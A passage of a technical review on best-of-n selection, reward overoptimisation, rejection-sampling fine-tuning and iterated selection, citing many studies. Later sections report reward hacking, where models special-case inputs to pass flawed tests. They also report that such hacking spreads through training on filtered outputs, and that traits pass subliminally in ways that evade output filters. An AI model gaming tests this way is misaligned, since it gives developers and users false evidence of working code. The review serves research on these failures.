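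Some of that movement is unrelated to the score. Training may change a model's phrasing in ways that add divergence without changing either score. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence. A larger divergence therefore doesn't mean that a trained model is more heavily optimised than best-of-n.

The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score. At first, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later reached a higher gold peak. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold score. The penalty acted like stopping training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

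### Finding the peak

If quality rises and then falls, the practical problem is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues call the best setting the hacking threshold, and overoptimisation begins beyond it.

In one of their examples, true quality is proportional to u¹²·(1 − u), where u is the output's quantile by proxy score. Quality peaks at about the 92nd percentile and falls to zero at the very top. With peak quality scaled to 1, the output chosen by proxy score has an average quality of 0.19 with one sample, 0.68 with 12 or 13, 0.27 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000.

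Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that under best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and similar rules, average true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once as selection gets stronger. As printed, the theorem requires only that true quality be bounded and non-negative, which isn't enough. Suppose true quality is 1 for outputs with scores between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 for all others. Average true quality is then 0.31 with one sample, 0.35 with two, 0.12 with ten and 0.63 with a hundred. It rises, falls and rises again, so someone who stopped adding samples at the first decline would miss the higher quality available with a hundred.

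The proof is flawed because it applies a theorem about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion still holds if true quality, plotted against proxy rank, rises to a single peak and then falls. That is plausible for a score that works well except on unusual outputs, but a developer would have to check it.

Their method for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, starts from outputs that have both a proxy score and a true-quality score. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and looks for the n at which a slightly larger n would no longer change average quality. For best-of-n, the condition is

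∫ q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1,

where q(u) is the true quality at quantile u. The term in brackets is negative below u = e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so raising n takes probability from outputs below that line and gives it to those above. At n = 12 the line is at 0.92. The threshold is the point where the quality lost below the line equals the quality gained above it.

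But HedgeTune needs some true-quality scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a stronger model or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Those scores only stand in for true quality, so the resulting setting is only as good as they are.

One test of the idea used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, with the scores of the top few percent corrupted so that better summaries scored lower. Even when only the top 5% were corrupt, soft best-of-n with a tuned β beat plain best-of-n by about 10% once n reached about 50. A more realistic test used proxies of 44 million parameters, trained on a larger reward model's preferences. Some proxies' scores conflicted with the larger model's from the start, and for those the best choice was not to select at all.

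### What limits any selection rule

Tuning n avoids the decline, but another rule might still do better with the same flawed score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with the best that any rule could achieve.

The analysis assumes that scores and true quality lie between zero and a fixed maximum, which excludes heavy tails. The score's error, ε, is its root mean squared error on the reference model's outputs. The rule succeeds if its outputs have high average true quality relative to those of a comparator, a better distribution that the rule tries to match. Coverage, C, is the average of the comparator's reweighting factor w over the comparator's own outputs. A large C means that the reference model rarely produces outputs that are common under the comparator.

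No rule can guarantee a shortfall below about √C · ε, because some combination of model and score will defeat it. For best-of-n, the guaranteed shortfall is, up to constants and logarithms,

C/n + √n · ε.

The first term falls as n grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The second term rises because best-of-n multiplies each output's probability by at most n, so it can raise the mean squared error on the selected outputs to as much as n·ε².

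The best compromise is to set n proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), which leaves a shortfall that scales with ε^(2/3) instead of ε. If ε is 0.01, that is about 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues construct cases where best-of-n has a shortfall this large, so a better proof can't remove the gap.

The gap closes when the largest factor by which the comparator multiplies the reference model's probability of an answer is not much bigger than the average factor. This holds for tasks where answers are either right or wrong, because a comparator that gives only right answers, in the reference model's own proportions, multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. Well-tuned best-of-n is then close to optimal.

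For other tasks, Huang and colleagues propose a rule that they call inference-time pessimism. It aims for the factor

w = (score − λ)/β, or zero if the score is below λ,

where β controls caution and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software draws n samples to estimate λ, then accepts samples with probability proportional to w and returns the first one accepted. The factor rises in a straight line with the score, so outputs with extreme scores gain much less than under a strong exponential tilt. With the right β, the rule reaches the limit of √C · ε, up to a constant, and for a fixed β its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. It needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε, somewhat more than best-of-n needs for its weaker guarantee.

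The pessimistic rule had a smaller advantage over best-of-n in the experiments than in the theory. With Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems by 5.6%, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. With a better reward model, best-of-n was marginally ahead on all three test sets, and many differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues tuned β for it but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They point out that all the tasks had right-or-wrong answers, and that their theory predicts little difference on such tasks.

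### Average quality or win rate

A year later, one of the same researchers co-wrote *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026), which proves that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in both the quality of the result and the number of samples. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different assumptions.

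| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true quality | Win rate on true quality, first against the reference model |
| Error of the score | Mean squared error | How often the score and true quality disagree about which of two outputs is better |
| Reach of the reference model | The comparator's average reweighting factor | Roughly, how often the comparator's factor exceeds a set level |
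| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall short of the optimum | Optimal |
| Best-of-n with n too large | True quality can fall | Win rate can fall |

Sriraman and Block argue that their measures suit best-of-n better because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. They add that a "true" numerical score may not exist in any useful sense when developers train reward models only on comparisons.

The choice between average quality and win rate matters most when the worst outputs are very bad. Suppose answer E in the wine example were dangerous and had a true quality of −100. Best-of-2 would lower average quality from −1.3 to −5.3. But it would still win 60% of comparisons with the reference model on true quality, and best-of-4 would win 65%, the same rates as if E were merely useless. Win rate is therefore a reasonable measure of the style and helpfulness of chat replies, but a poor measure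 of rare, serious harm.

Under Sriraman and Block's assumptions, best-of-n still overoptimises if n is too large. They therefore add a penalty for moving too far from the reference model, and prove that the resulting rule is optimal and doesn't deteriorate as n grows. They also show that the earlier pessimistic rule can be arbitrarily worse on win rate.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

If scores mislead mainly on unusual outputs, a developer can lower the scores of those outputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a small second network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts less accurately on unfamiliar text, so its error measures how unusual a response is. Their method, "caution", subtracts a multiple of that error from each response's score and picks the response with the highest adjusted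 score.

They generated up to 512 responses per problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K training problems. The table gives percentage accuracy at the best n, then at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
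| Familiarity alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution reduces the accuracy lost to oversampling from 7.7 points to 1.5. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy with caution rises steadily with the number of samples, but their table shows a small decline. Their reported 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy compares caution's best result with the reward model's result at 512 samples. When both use 512 samples, the improvement is 9.6 points, or about 13%.

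On the two harder test sets, using the penalty alone works better than combining it with the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the reward model picks a wrong answer more than 98% of the time when choosing among 512 samples. Familiarity may help partly by favoring answers in the required format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model gave a high score to a long, wrong answer that did not follow the format, and the penalty moved it far down the ranking.

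A predictor that was too accurate worked less well because it also reproduced the activations of unusual responses and so failed to flag them. Even when the penalty works, it can lower the score of an excellent answer, which can be just as unfamiliar as a misleading one. The penalty therefore protects users from the reward model's mistakes partly by giving up some of the rare, very good outputs that make large samples worth drawing.

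## What changes when the selected outputs become training data?

Training a model on its own selected outputs changes its weights, the numbers it uses to calculate every probability, so the training also affects replies that nobody scored.

### One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, used the method on mathematics problems, where software can check the final answer. They call it RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning. One round has three steps:

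1. The current model generates four replies to each of 1,024 problems.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one, and the software discards the wrong replies.
3. Training adjusts the weights to raise the sum of the log-probabilities of the remaining replies.

For each token of a kept reply, the training in step 3 raises the probability that the model produces that token after the preceding text, and lowers the combined probability of the other possible tokens. The next round samples from the adjusted model.

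If the model learned the kept replies perfectly, the probability of every wrong reply would drop to zero, and the probability of every correct reply would rise by the same factor, 1 divided by the pass rate. With a pass rate of 20%, each correct reply would become 5 times as likely. A real round of training takes only small steps in that direction.

### The same first step as reinforcement learning

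Policy-gradient methods, a large family within reinforcement learning, change the weights in the direction that most quickly raises the average reward J. That direction is

∇J = average of r(x) · ∇ log p(x),

where the average runs over outputs x sampled from the current model and r(x) is the reward. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the failures contribute nothing. What remains is the sum of ∇ log p(x) over the passing outputs, which is exactly the direction of step 3. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly treats RAFT as a special case of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with rewards of 1 or 0.

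A model with three possible outputs gives a numerical example of the match. Each output has one adjustable weight, and the standard softmax formula turns the weights into probabilities, with a higher weight giving a higher probability.

| Output | Result | Probability | Change in weight, policy gradient | Change in weight, fine-tuning on passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.15 | +0.12 | +0.60 |
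| B | pass | 0.05 | +0.04 | +0.20 |
| C | fail | 0.80 | −0.16 | −0.80 |

The last column has the same direction as the one before it but is five times as large, because fine-tuning averages over only the passing outputs, which make up a fifth of the samples.

After the first step, fine-tuning on a fixed set keeps using the same outputs. It moves A and B towards 75% and 25%, their shares of that set, and no further. A policy-gradient method draws new outputs from the changed model. A appears more often than B, so the updates raise its probability more, and its lead grows. By the time this model passes 99% of the time, A has 96.5% of the probability and B only 2.5%, although both earn the same reward. Frequent resampling causes this narrowing, so RAFT would produce the same result if developers took one small step per round and then sampled again.

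Most developers save computation by updating the model several times on each batch of samples, so the later updates use samples from a slightly older version of the model. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and caps that ratio. Xiong and colleagues added this correction to RAFT and called the result RAFT++. Using the ratio without the cap performed worse than plain RAFT.

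### What the discarded failures were worth

Xiong and colleagues trained two small open models and tested them on three sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Learns from failures? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards +1 and −1 | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
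| GRPO | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | yes, from mixed groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores each reply relative to the average of its group. RAFT++, which discards every failed reply, scored 0.2 points lower than GRPO on one model and 0.8 points lower on the other. Gaps this small deserve little weight because the researchers tuned each method separately and reported its best result.

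Failures add so little partly because, on average, they push the model in the same direction as the passes. The average of ∇ log p(x) over all outputs is zero, so changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to +1 and −1 only doubles the expected gradient. In a small sample, however, the two reward schemes can have different effects. When all four replies to a problem are wrong, RAFT skips the problem, while REINFORCE with a reward of −1 makes all four less likely without indicating which replies should become more likely. Xiong and colleagues found that training on such problems can significantly harm the model. GRPO ignores these problems automatically, because no reply's reward differs from the group average when all the replies are equally wrong. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE to this omission. Their own method, Reinforce-Rej, drops problems whose replies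 are all wrong or all correct and learns from the rest.

Discarding failures more clearly reduced variety. RAFT improved faster than GRPO for the first 100 to 200 rounds, but its outputs quickly became less random. That left later rounds less variety to select from, and GRPO overtook it. Hard problems also drop out of the training set. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, four samples will all fail 99.6% of the time, leaving nothing to train on.

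### From expert iteration to verifier rewards

Training on selected outputs predates chat models. In expert iteration (2017), researchers trained a game-playing network to imitate moves that a slower search had found. STaR (2022) applied a similar loop to written reasoning. As Xiong and colleagues describe it, STaR generates one reply per problem and restarts each round from the original model. For difficult problems, it puts the correct answer in the prompt so the model can write reasoning that leads to it. In 2023, ReST, RAFT and Llama 2 used many samples per prompt.

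OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 then made reinforcement learning with automatic checkers the main way of training reasoning models. Xiong and colleagues note that GRPO became the default in many open projects, often without a stated reason. These methods still select data. Developers commonly remove problems that are too easy or too hard before training, and GRPO effectively removes more during training, because the gradient is zero when all the answers in a group get the same reward.

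Models also learn from other models' outputs. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives as examples large synthetic training sets, models refined on their own outputs, and pretrained models that learn from the replies of their chat versions. In on-policy distillation, which is increasingly common, a student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies its probabilities for each next token.

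### Beyond the scored prompts

A trained model keeps the effect of selection without drawing n samples for every query.

Training also changes replies to prompts for which no outputs were selected, because the same weights produce every reply. In the table, plain RAFT raised Qwen's accuracy from 23.6% to 52.3% on problems from three benchmarks, although the training problems came from a separate collection, Numina-Math. The limit on how far best-of-n can raise an output's probability doesn't apply to prompts outside the selection step, where the model's behaviour depends on how training generalises.

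Training on a selected output also reinforces properties other than the one it was selected for. A correct solution has a style, a choice of words and a line of reasoning, and training on it makes all of them more likely.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues sequences of random three-digit numbers. Software discards any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies. In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training.

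Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistently in open models. Nief and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen2.5-7B and several animals, asking each student 50 questions and collecting 100 replies to each. Under Qwen's usual instructions, the strongest result for the wolf was an increase from 8.9% to 50.4% in the share of replies naming it.

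Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of imitation can't move the student away from the teacher's trait, whatever the data. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a little training moved the teacher's weights by a vector Δ. Its outputs on some set of inputs then change by approximately JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to weights. A student that starts from the same weights and reduces its squared error against those outputs moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of that movement with the teacher's is

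Δᵀ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative, even if the inputs are only numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, and the overlap can then have either sign. The result doesn't show how far the student moves towards the teacher, so experiments have to measure that.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured subliminal learning in small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on numbers the teachers generated, and compared these students with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model.

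| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but it is much weaker without them. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

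### How the trait travels, and how robust it is

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in that direction, and a student trained on the teacher's numbers learns a similar shift. When the researchers removed the direction from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost nothing passed to the student. This also explains why some traits fail to transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested in Qwen, adding the teacher's direction to an untrained model never produced the preference, and students didn't acquire it either.

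Nief and colleagues argue that the phenomenon depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank of this addition sets how complex it can be. Students named the wolf in 1% of replies at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512, and full fine-tuning produced no effect. The effect also depended on context. The rate fell to 19.9% when the researchers trained the rank-32 student with Qwen's default instructions but tested it with a ChatGPT instruction.

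Blank and colleagues, too, found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. Tang and colleagues later obtained it with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, a far smaller model, so calling the effect an artifact is too strong. But it does depend on training settings, and a developer can't assume that it will or won't occur in a given run.

A filter that inspects replies one at a time may have nothing to find. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then replaced the numbers in an ordinary model's replies with random draws at those frequencies. The altered data carried the preference only in the proportions of numbers across thousands of sequences, yet it kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models. In OLMo, another family of open models, it kept 5% to 36%. In larger chat models, other researchers found that shuffling a teacher's numbers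 removed most of the effect. Order and context evidently matter more in OLMo and the larger chat models than in Pythia.

The trait can also persist through repeated filtering. Vo and colleagues gave three copies of Qwen2.5-7B a preference for owls and ran ten generations from each. Every generation was a fresh copy of the original model, trained only on numbers the previous generation produced. The teachers named the owl in every reply. The first students named it in 55.6% of replies, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The untrained model never named it in 300 replies. Two of the three starting models had unusually many outputs that passed the filter, so these rates don't describe a typical teacher.

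When Vo and colleagues removed the default instructions during testing, the tenth generation never named the owl, although its internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction. A test of behaviour in one context can miss a trait that training passed on. A test for only one trait can also miss others, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that training on a teacher's numbers can also raise the probability of related traits.

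### Correct answers with suspect reasoning

A preference for owls is harmless, and nobody was selecting against it. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) tested whether training can pass on the behaviour that selection removes.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass the wrong test only by treating its input as a special case, which they counted as a hack. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if that took special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten solutions per problem, selected ones without hacks, and used a model as a judge to help remove any hacks that remained. They also checked many solutions by hand and removed two or three hacks the judge had missed. The final training set had 146 solutions.

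One copy of the model trained on these solutions with the original instructions, and its hack rate fell, as expected. Another copy trained on the same solutions without the instructions that encouraged hacking. It hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than the model did before this training, even though every solution it learned from was honest.

The tendency to cheat probably came from the reasoning that the model wrote before each program. Half of the 146 texts mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a program that finds the largest of three numbers. It proposed returning the first number in some cases to satisfy the tests, but its program returned the largest. The filter checked only the program, but training raised the probability of every token, including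 those in the proposal to cheat.

Subliminal learning could have contributed, since the student was a copy of the model that wrote the solutions. Azarbal and colleagues therefore trained other OpenAI models on the same data. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often. However, every model hacked more after training without the instructions than after training with them. So the readable content of the reasoning probably matters, although some subliminal transfer between related models remains possible. Training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, would separate the two explanations better, as readers suggested and the researchers agreed.

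The study covers one kind of task, and according to the study, the mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. But it shows that perfect outcome labels don't guarantee an honest model. The answers STaR puts in the prompt create a similar risk, because they can also shape reasoning that a check on the final answer doesn't examine.

### Training on outputs that exploit the score

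When the filter is flawed, outputs that exploit its flaws enter the training set. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines whether training on such outputs affects a model's behavior beyond the exploit. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4o on coding outputs that exploited flaws in the reward and a second copy on outputs that didn't, then compared their answers to unrelated questions.

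On the main test of harmful behaviour, both copies scored 0%. The researchers suspected subtler effects, so they tested for deception on three more datasets and concluded that learning to exploit rewards causes some misaligned behaviour. They also measured a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity they had linked to broadly harmful replies. It was more active in the copy trained on exploits, even on questions where both copies behaved well. They call this suggestive evidence of an early warning. This is weaker evidence than harmful behaviour would be, because a more active feature may never affect what the model does.

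### Is filtering safer than training on the score?

If training transmits so much, a developer might prefer to filter outputs without retraining the model. AI safety researchers argued over this in December 2022 under a post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*. Buck thought RLHF seemed no worse than filtering for getting helpful outputs.

A researcher writing as davidad disagreed. Human raters make systematic errors, such as preferring an impressive made-up answer to "I don't know". In ordinary text, impressive reasoning tends to go with sound reasoning, and a pretrained model inherits part of that correlation. According to davidad, filtering only picks among texts in which the correlation still holds, while training on the ratings pushes the model to become impressive in whatever way is easiest, which can break the correlation.

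Buck replied that training with a KL penalty, if it reaches its optimum, produces an exponential tilt, which reweights outputs by score as best-of-n does. Tilting preserves the correlation between two correlated normal variables. Suppose impressiveness and soundness each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The most impressive of 1,000 outputs is 3.24 above average in impressiveness and about 1.62 above average in soundness. A trained model could raise impressiveness by 3.24 without changing soundness, but the KL divergence would be 7.0 nats. If soundness also rises by 1.62, the divergence is only 5.2 nats, so the penalty favours keeping the correlation.

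This defence has two weak points. Another participant, LawrenceC, imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. Keeping only sentences that score above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 draws. Tilting, however, makes the adversarial sentence dominate before the ordinary sentences improve much. At β = 0.0001 the adversarial sentence already has 2% of the probability, and at β = 0.0002 it has 99.8%, while the average score of the ordinary sentences has risen only from 50 to about 50.2. The same reward model can therefore be safe to filter with but unsafe to train on, although capping scores at 100 would remove the problem.

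The other weak point is that training may not reach the optimum. Sam Marks constructed a model with three parts. A produces text that is true and persuasive, B produces text that is only true, and C produces text that is only persuasive. Training can change the weight of each part, but the weights must add up to 1. If C is the most persuasive, training on persuasiveness gives it all the weight and truth falls to zero. As an illustration, if the weights start equal and the parts have average strengths of 1 for A and B and 2 for C, each with a standard deviation of 3, the model starts at 1.0 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. Training raises persuasiveness to 2.0 and lowers truth to 0. Filtering the starting model's outputs for a persuasiveness of 2.0 gives an average truth of 1.17, and finding such an output takes only a few samples.

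Paul Christiano objected that the example assumes its conclusion, because this model can't be more truthful and more persuasive at once. Marks himself doubted that his example describes real overoptimisation, because best-of-n causes no harm in the example but real overoptimisation also occurs under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues' comparison of the two methods at equal proxy scores did not favour filtering either.

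Filtering may also seem safe only because it is weak. Erik Jenner suggested that people rarely filter hard enough to match a trained model's ratings, and that doing so could cause as much damage as training. If C in Marks's example had an average strength of 20 instead of 2, filtering would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ samples to match the trained model.

According to the discussion, training often produces text 30 nats from the original model, and sampling would need about 10¹³ draws to go as far. The arithmetic is right. An output class that the original model produces with probability e⁻³⁰ turns up once in 1.07 × 10¹³ draws, and best-of-n needs about 2.9 × 10¹³ samples to reach a divergence of 30 nats, which is more than any developer can filter.

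But not all of a 30-nat divergence necessarily comes from pressure to raise the score. If training shifts the odds between two words from 50:50 to 72:28 at each of 300 tokens, the divergence is also 30 nats, yet the outputs may change only in style. This may be one reason reinforcement learning produced more divergence than best-of-n in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The figure shows that training can lead to outputs that sampling never will, for better or worse, but not that those outputs exploit the score or that the best of 10¹³ samples would be safe.

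The argument also leaves out what a model learns from the selected outputs besides how to score well. If Azarbal and colleagues had given their 146 filtered solutions to users, the users would have received no hacks, but training on those solutions raised the hack rate. Filtering protects against hacks only if the developer doesn't then train a model on the filtered outputs.

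## How does selection compound over steps and rounds?

Developers who retrain a model on its best outputs often do so repeatedly. Each new round samples from a model that the previous round shifted towards higher scores, so the effects multiply.

### Rounds multiply the number of samples

In the ideal case, the model learns the best-of-n distribution perfectly. Let u be an output's quantile under the original model. The best of n original draws lies at or below u with probability u^n. After perfect retraining, a single draw from the new model has that same probability. The best of n new draws lies at or below u only if all n do, which has probability

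(u^n)^n = u^(n²).

Picking the best of n draws from a best-of-n distribution gives the distribution of the best of n² original draws. Each further round raises the cumulative distribution function of the scores to the nth power again, so k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-n^k. A knockout tournament works the same way: if sixteen players are split into groups of four, the best of the four group winners is also the best of all sixteen. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this result.

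The table follows five rounds of best-of-4.

| Rounds | Samples drawn per prompt | Equivalent n | KL from the original model (nats) | Sum of the per-round KLs (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 12 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 4.55 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 20 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 3.18 |

Five rounds of retraining on the best of four samples use twenty samples per prompt and match the selection pressure of picking the best of 1,024, provided the model generalises beyond the replies it is trained on. A reply in the top 0.1% appears among the first four samples only 0.4% of the time. For nearly every prompt, the first round of training therefore has to make such replies about four times as likely without an example of one, which it can do only by generalising from good replies given to other prompts.

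The final divergence is 5.9 nats, much larger than the 3.2-nat sum of the per-round divergences. An output's total log reweighting factor is the sum of its log factors from the five rounds, but the final divergence averages that sum over the final outputs. Almost all of these outputs rank near the top of the original model's range, where the first round's factor was close to 4. The first round therefore contributes 1.38 nats to the final divergence, although its own divergence was only 0.64. The later rounds contribute 1.37, 1.34, 1.20 and 0.64. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor and added up the results would underestimate the final divergence by almost half.

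### Distillation with a moving anchor

BOND (best-of-N distillation) is a Google DeepMind method that, like BoNBoN, aims to train a model whose single outputs follow the best-of-n distribution. Choosing n in advance is difficult. A large n makes sampling take more compute and magnifies errors in the estimated quantiles u, because the reweighting factor contains u^(n−1). It can also lead to overoptimisation.

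The iterative version of BOND keeps n small and trains the model to match the best-of-n distribution of a second copy, called the anchor. After a set number of steps, the current model replaces the anchor, which moves the target further from the starting point.

Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summaries, replacing the anchor every 1,000 steps. With a fixed anchor and n set to 4, 8 or 16, the reward stopped rising early, soonest for the smallest n. With a moving anchor and n set to 2 or 4, it kept rising. Moving the anchor therefore allows strong selection with a small n, but at the same KL divergence from the original model, both versions reached about the same reward quantiles.

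The practical version, J-BOND, draws only three outputs per prompt, two from the anchor and one from the model in training. Training imitates the better anchor output and also penalises the model's own output by ln 16 if it scores below both anchor outputs. An output of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is (ln 16)/4, or ln 2. That is a reward of −ln 2, which equals the ideal reward, ln u, at u = 0.5.

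J-BOND also replaces the sudden anchor updates with gradual ones. At each step, the anchor's weights might move 2% of the way towards those of the model in training, which is roughly like replacing the anchor every 50 steps. If the model fully learned best-of-2 in each 50 steps, 1,000 steps would amount to best-of-1,048,576, but learning is incomplete, so the real figure is lower. On Google's Gemma 7B, gradual updates reached the same reward as sudden ones with a lower KL divergence. The divergence rose roughly linearly during training, as expected from the n^k result, because each late round of best-of-2 adds about 0.69 nats.

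Google used J-BOND to train its Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage of J-BOND that developers don't have to choose the strength of selection in advance. This is also a risk when the reward model is imperfect, because the proxy score can keep rising long after true quality has peaked.

The saving in samples also has to outweigh the computation used for repeated training. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes iterative BOND as too resource-intensive to be practical and proposes a more efficient method that aims for approximately the same end point.

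### Selecting one step at a time

Selection can also compound within a single output. A developer can sample n candidates for each step of a mathematical solution, keeping the one with the highest score before moving to the next step. Each selection multiplies the probability of the kept step by at most n, so the probability of a complete solution of T steps can increase by a factor of up to n^T.

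Here the divergences do add up. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the total is the sum of the average divergences at each step, which gives an upper limit of

T · (ln n − (n−1)/n).

Choosing the best of four candidates at each of ten steps gives at most 6.36 nats. The software generates 40 steps, as much text as four complete solutions. Choosing the best of four complete solutions gives at most 0.64 nats, and reaching 6.36 nats that way would take about 1,600 complete solutions.

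Selecting at each step can raise quality more than selecting among complete solutions. If the step scores are independent, normally distributed and add up to the quality of the solution, picking the best of four candidates at each of ten steps raises quality by an average of 10.3 standard deviations of a single step's score, compared with 3.3 for picking the best of four complete solutions.

Selecting at each step can lower accuracy when a step's score poorly predicts whether the finished solution will be correct. For example, suppose half of a model's solutions start with a neat approach that succeeds 10% of the time, and the other half with a clumsy approach that succeeds 60% of the time. Without selection, 35% of solutions are correct. If the scorer rates neat openings higher, best-of-4 at the first step picks a neat opening 94% of the time, and the success rate falls to 13%. Checking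 the final answers of four complete solutions instead would find a correct one 82% of the time.

A scorer's blind spots can also introduce a new mistake at every step. Suppose 5% of candidate steps contain a plausible mistake that the scorer ranks above every correct step. Using best-of-4 at every step then raises the share of ten-step solutions with at least one such mistake from 40% to 87%.

### Dawkins's weasel

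In *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins (1986) distinguishes single-step selection, in which every attempt starts from scratch, from cumulative selection, in which each attempt builds on the last success. He illustrates this with a program that tries to produce a line from *Hamlet*, "METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL". The line has 28 characters, each one of 26 letters or a space, so the chance that a random phrase of that length matches it is one in 27^28, or about one in 10^40.

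Dawkins's program starts from a random phrase and makes many copies of it, with occasional errors. It keeps the copy closest to a target line, copies that one, and repeats. Three runs reached the target after 43, 64 and 41 generations. Even with a thousand copies per generation, the longest run would have needed only 64,000 phrases. The program succeeds because each correct letter counts toward a phrase's score, and because the imperfect copies of a good phrase often include a better one.

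Ordinary best-of-n is single-step selection, since every query starts from the same model. Retraining on the selected outputs makes selection cumulative. If a model started by generating random phrases, 67 rounds of best-of-4, each learned perfectly, would raise the probability of a particular target line from about 10^−40 to 84%.

Dawkins warned that his weasel program is misleading about evolution, because it compares every phrase with a distant target and evolution has no such target. Retraining against a fixed reward model is closer to the program than evolution is, since the same reward model scores every round. But the program creates new phrases through copying errors, whereas perfect retraining only changes the probabilities of phrases the model could already produce.

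### Retraining on what people choose

Ferbach and colleagues analyse cumulative selection under their softer rule for users who choose among K items. When K is very large and the model learns the chosen items perfectly, each round gives

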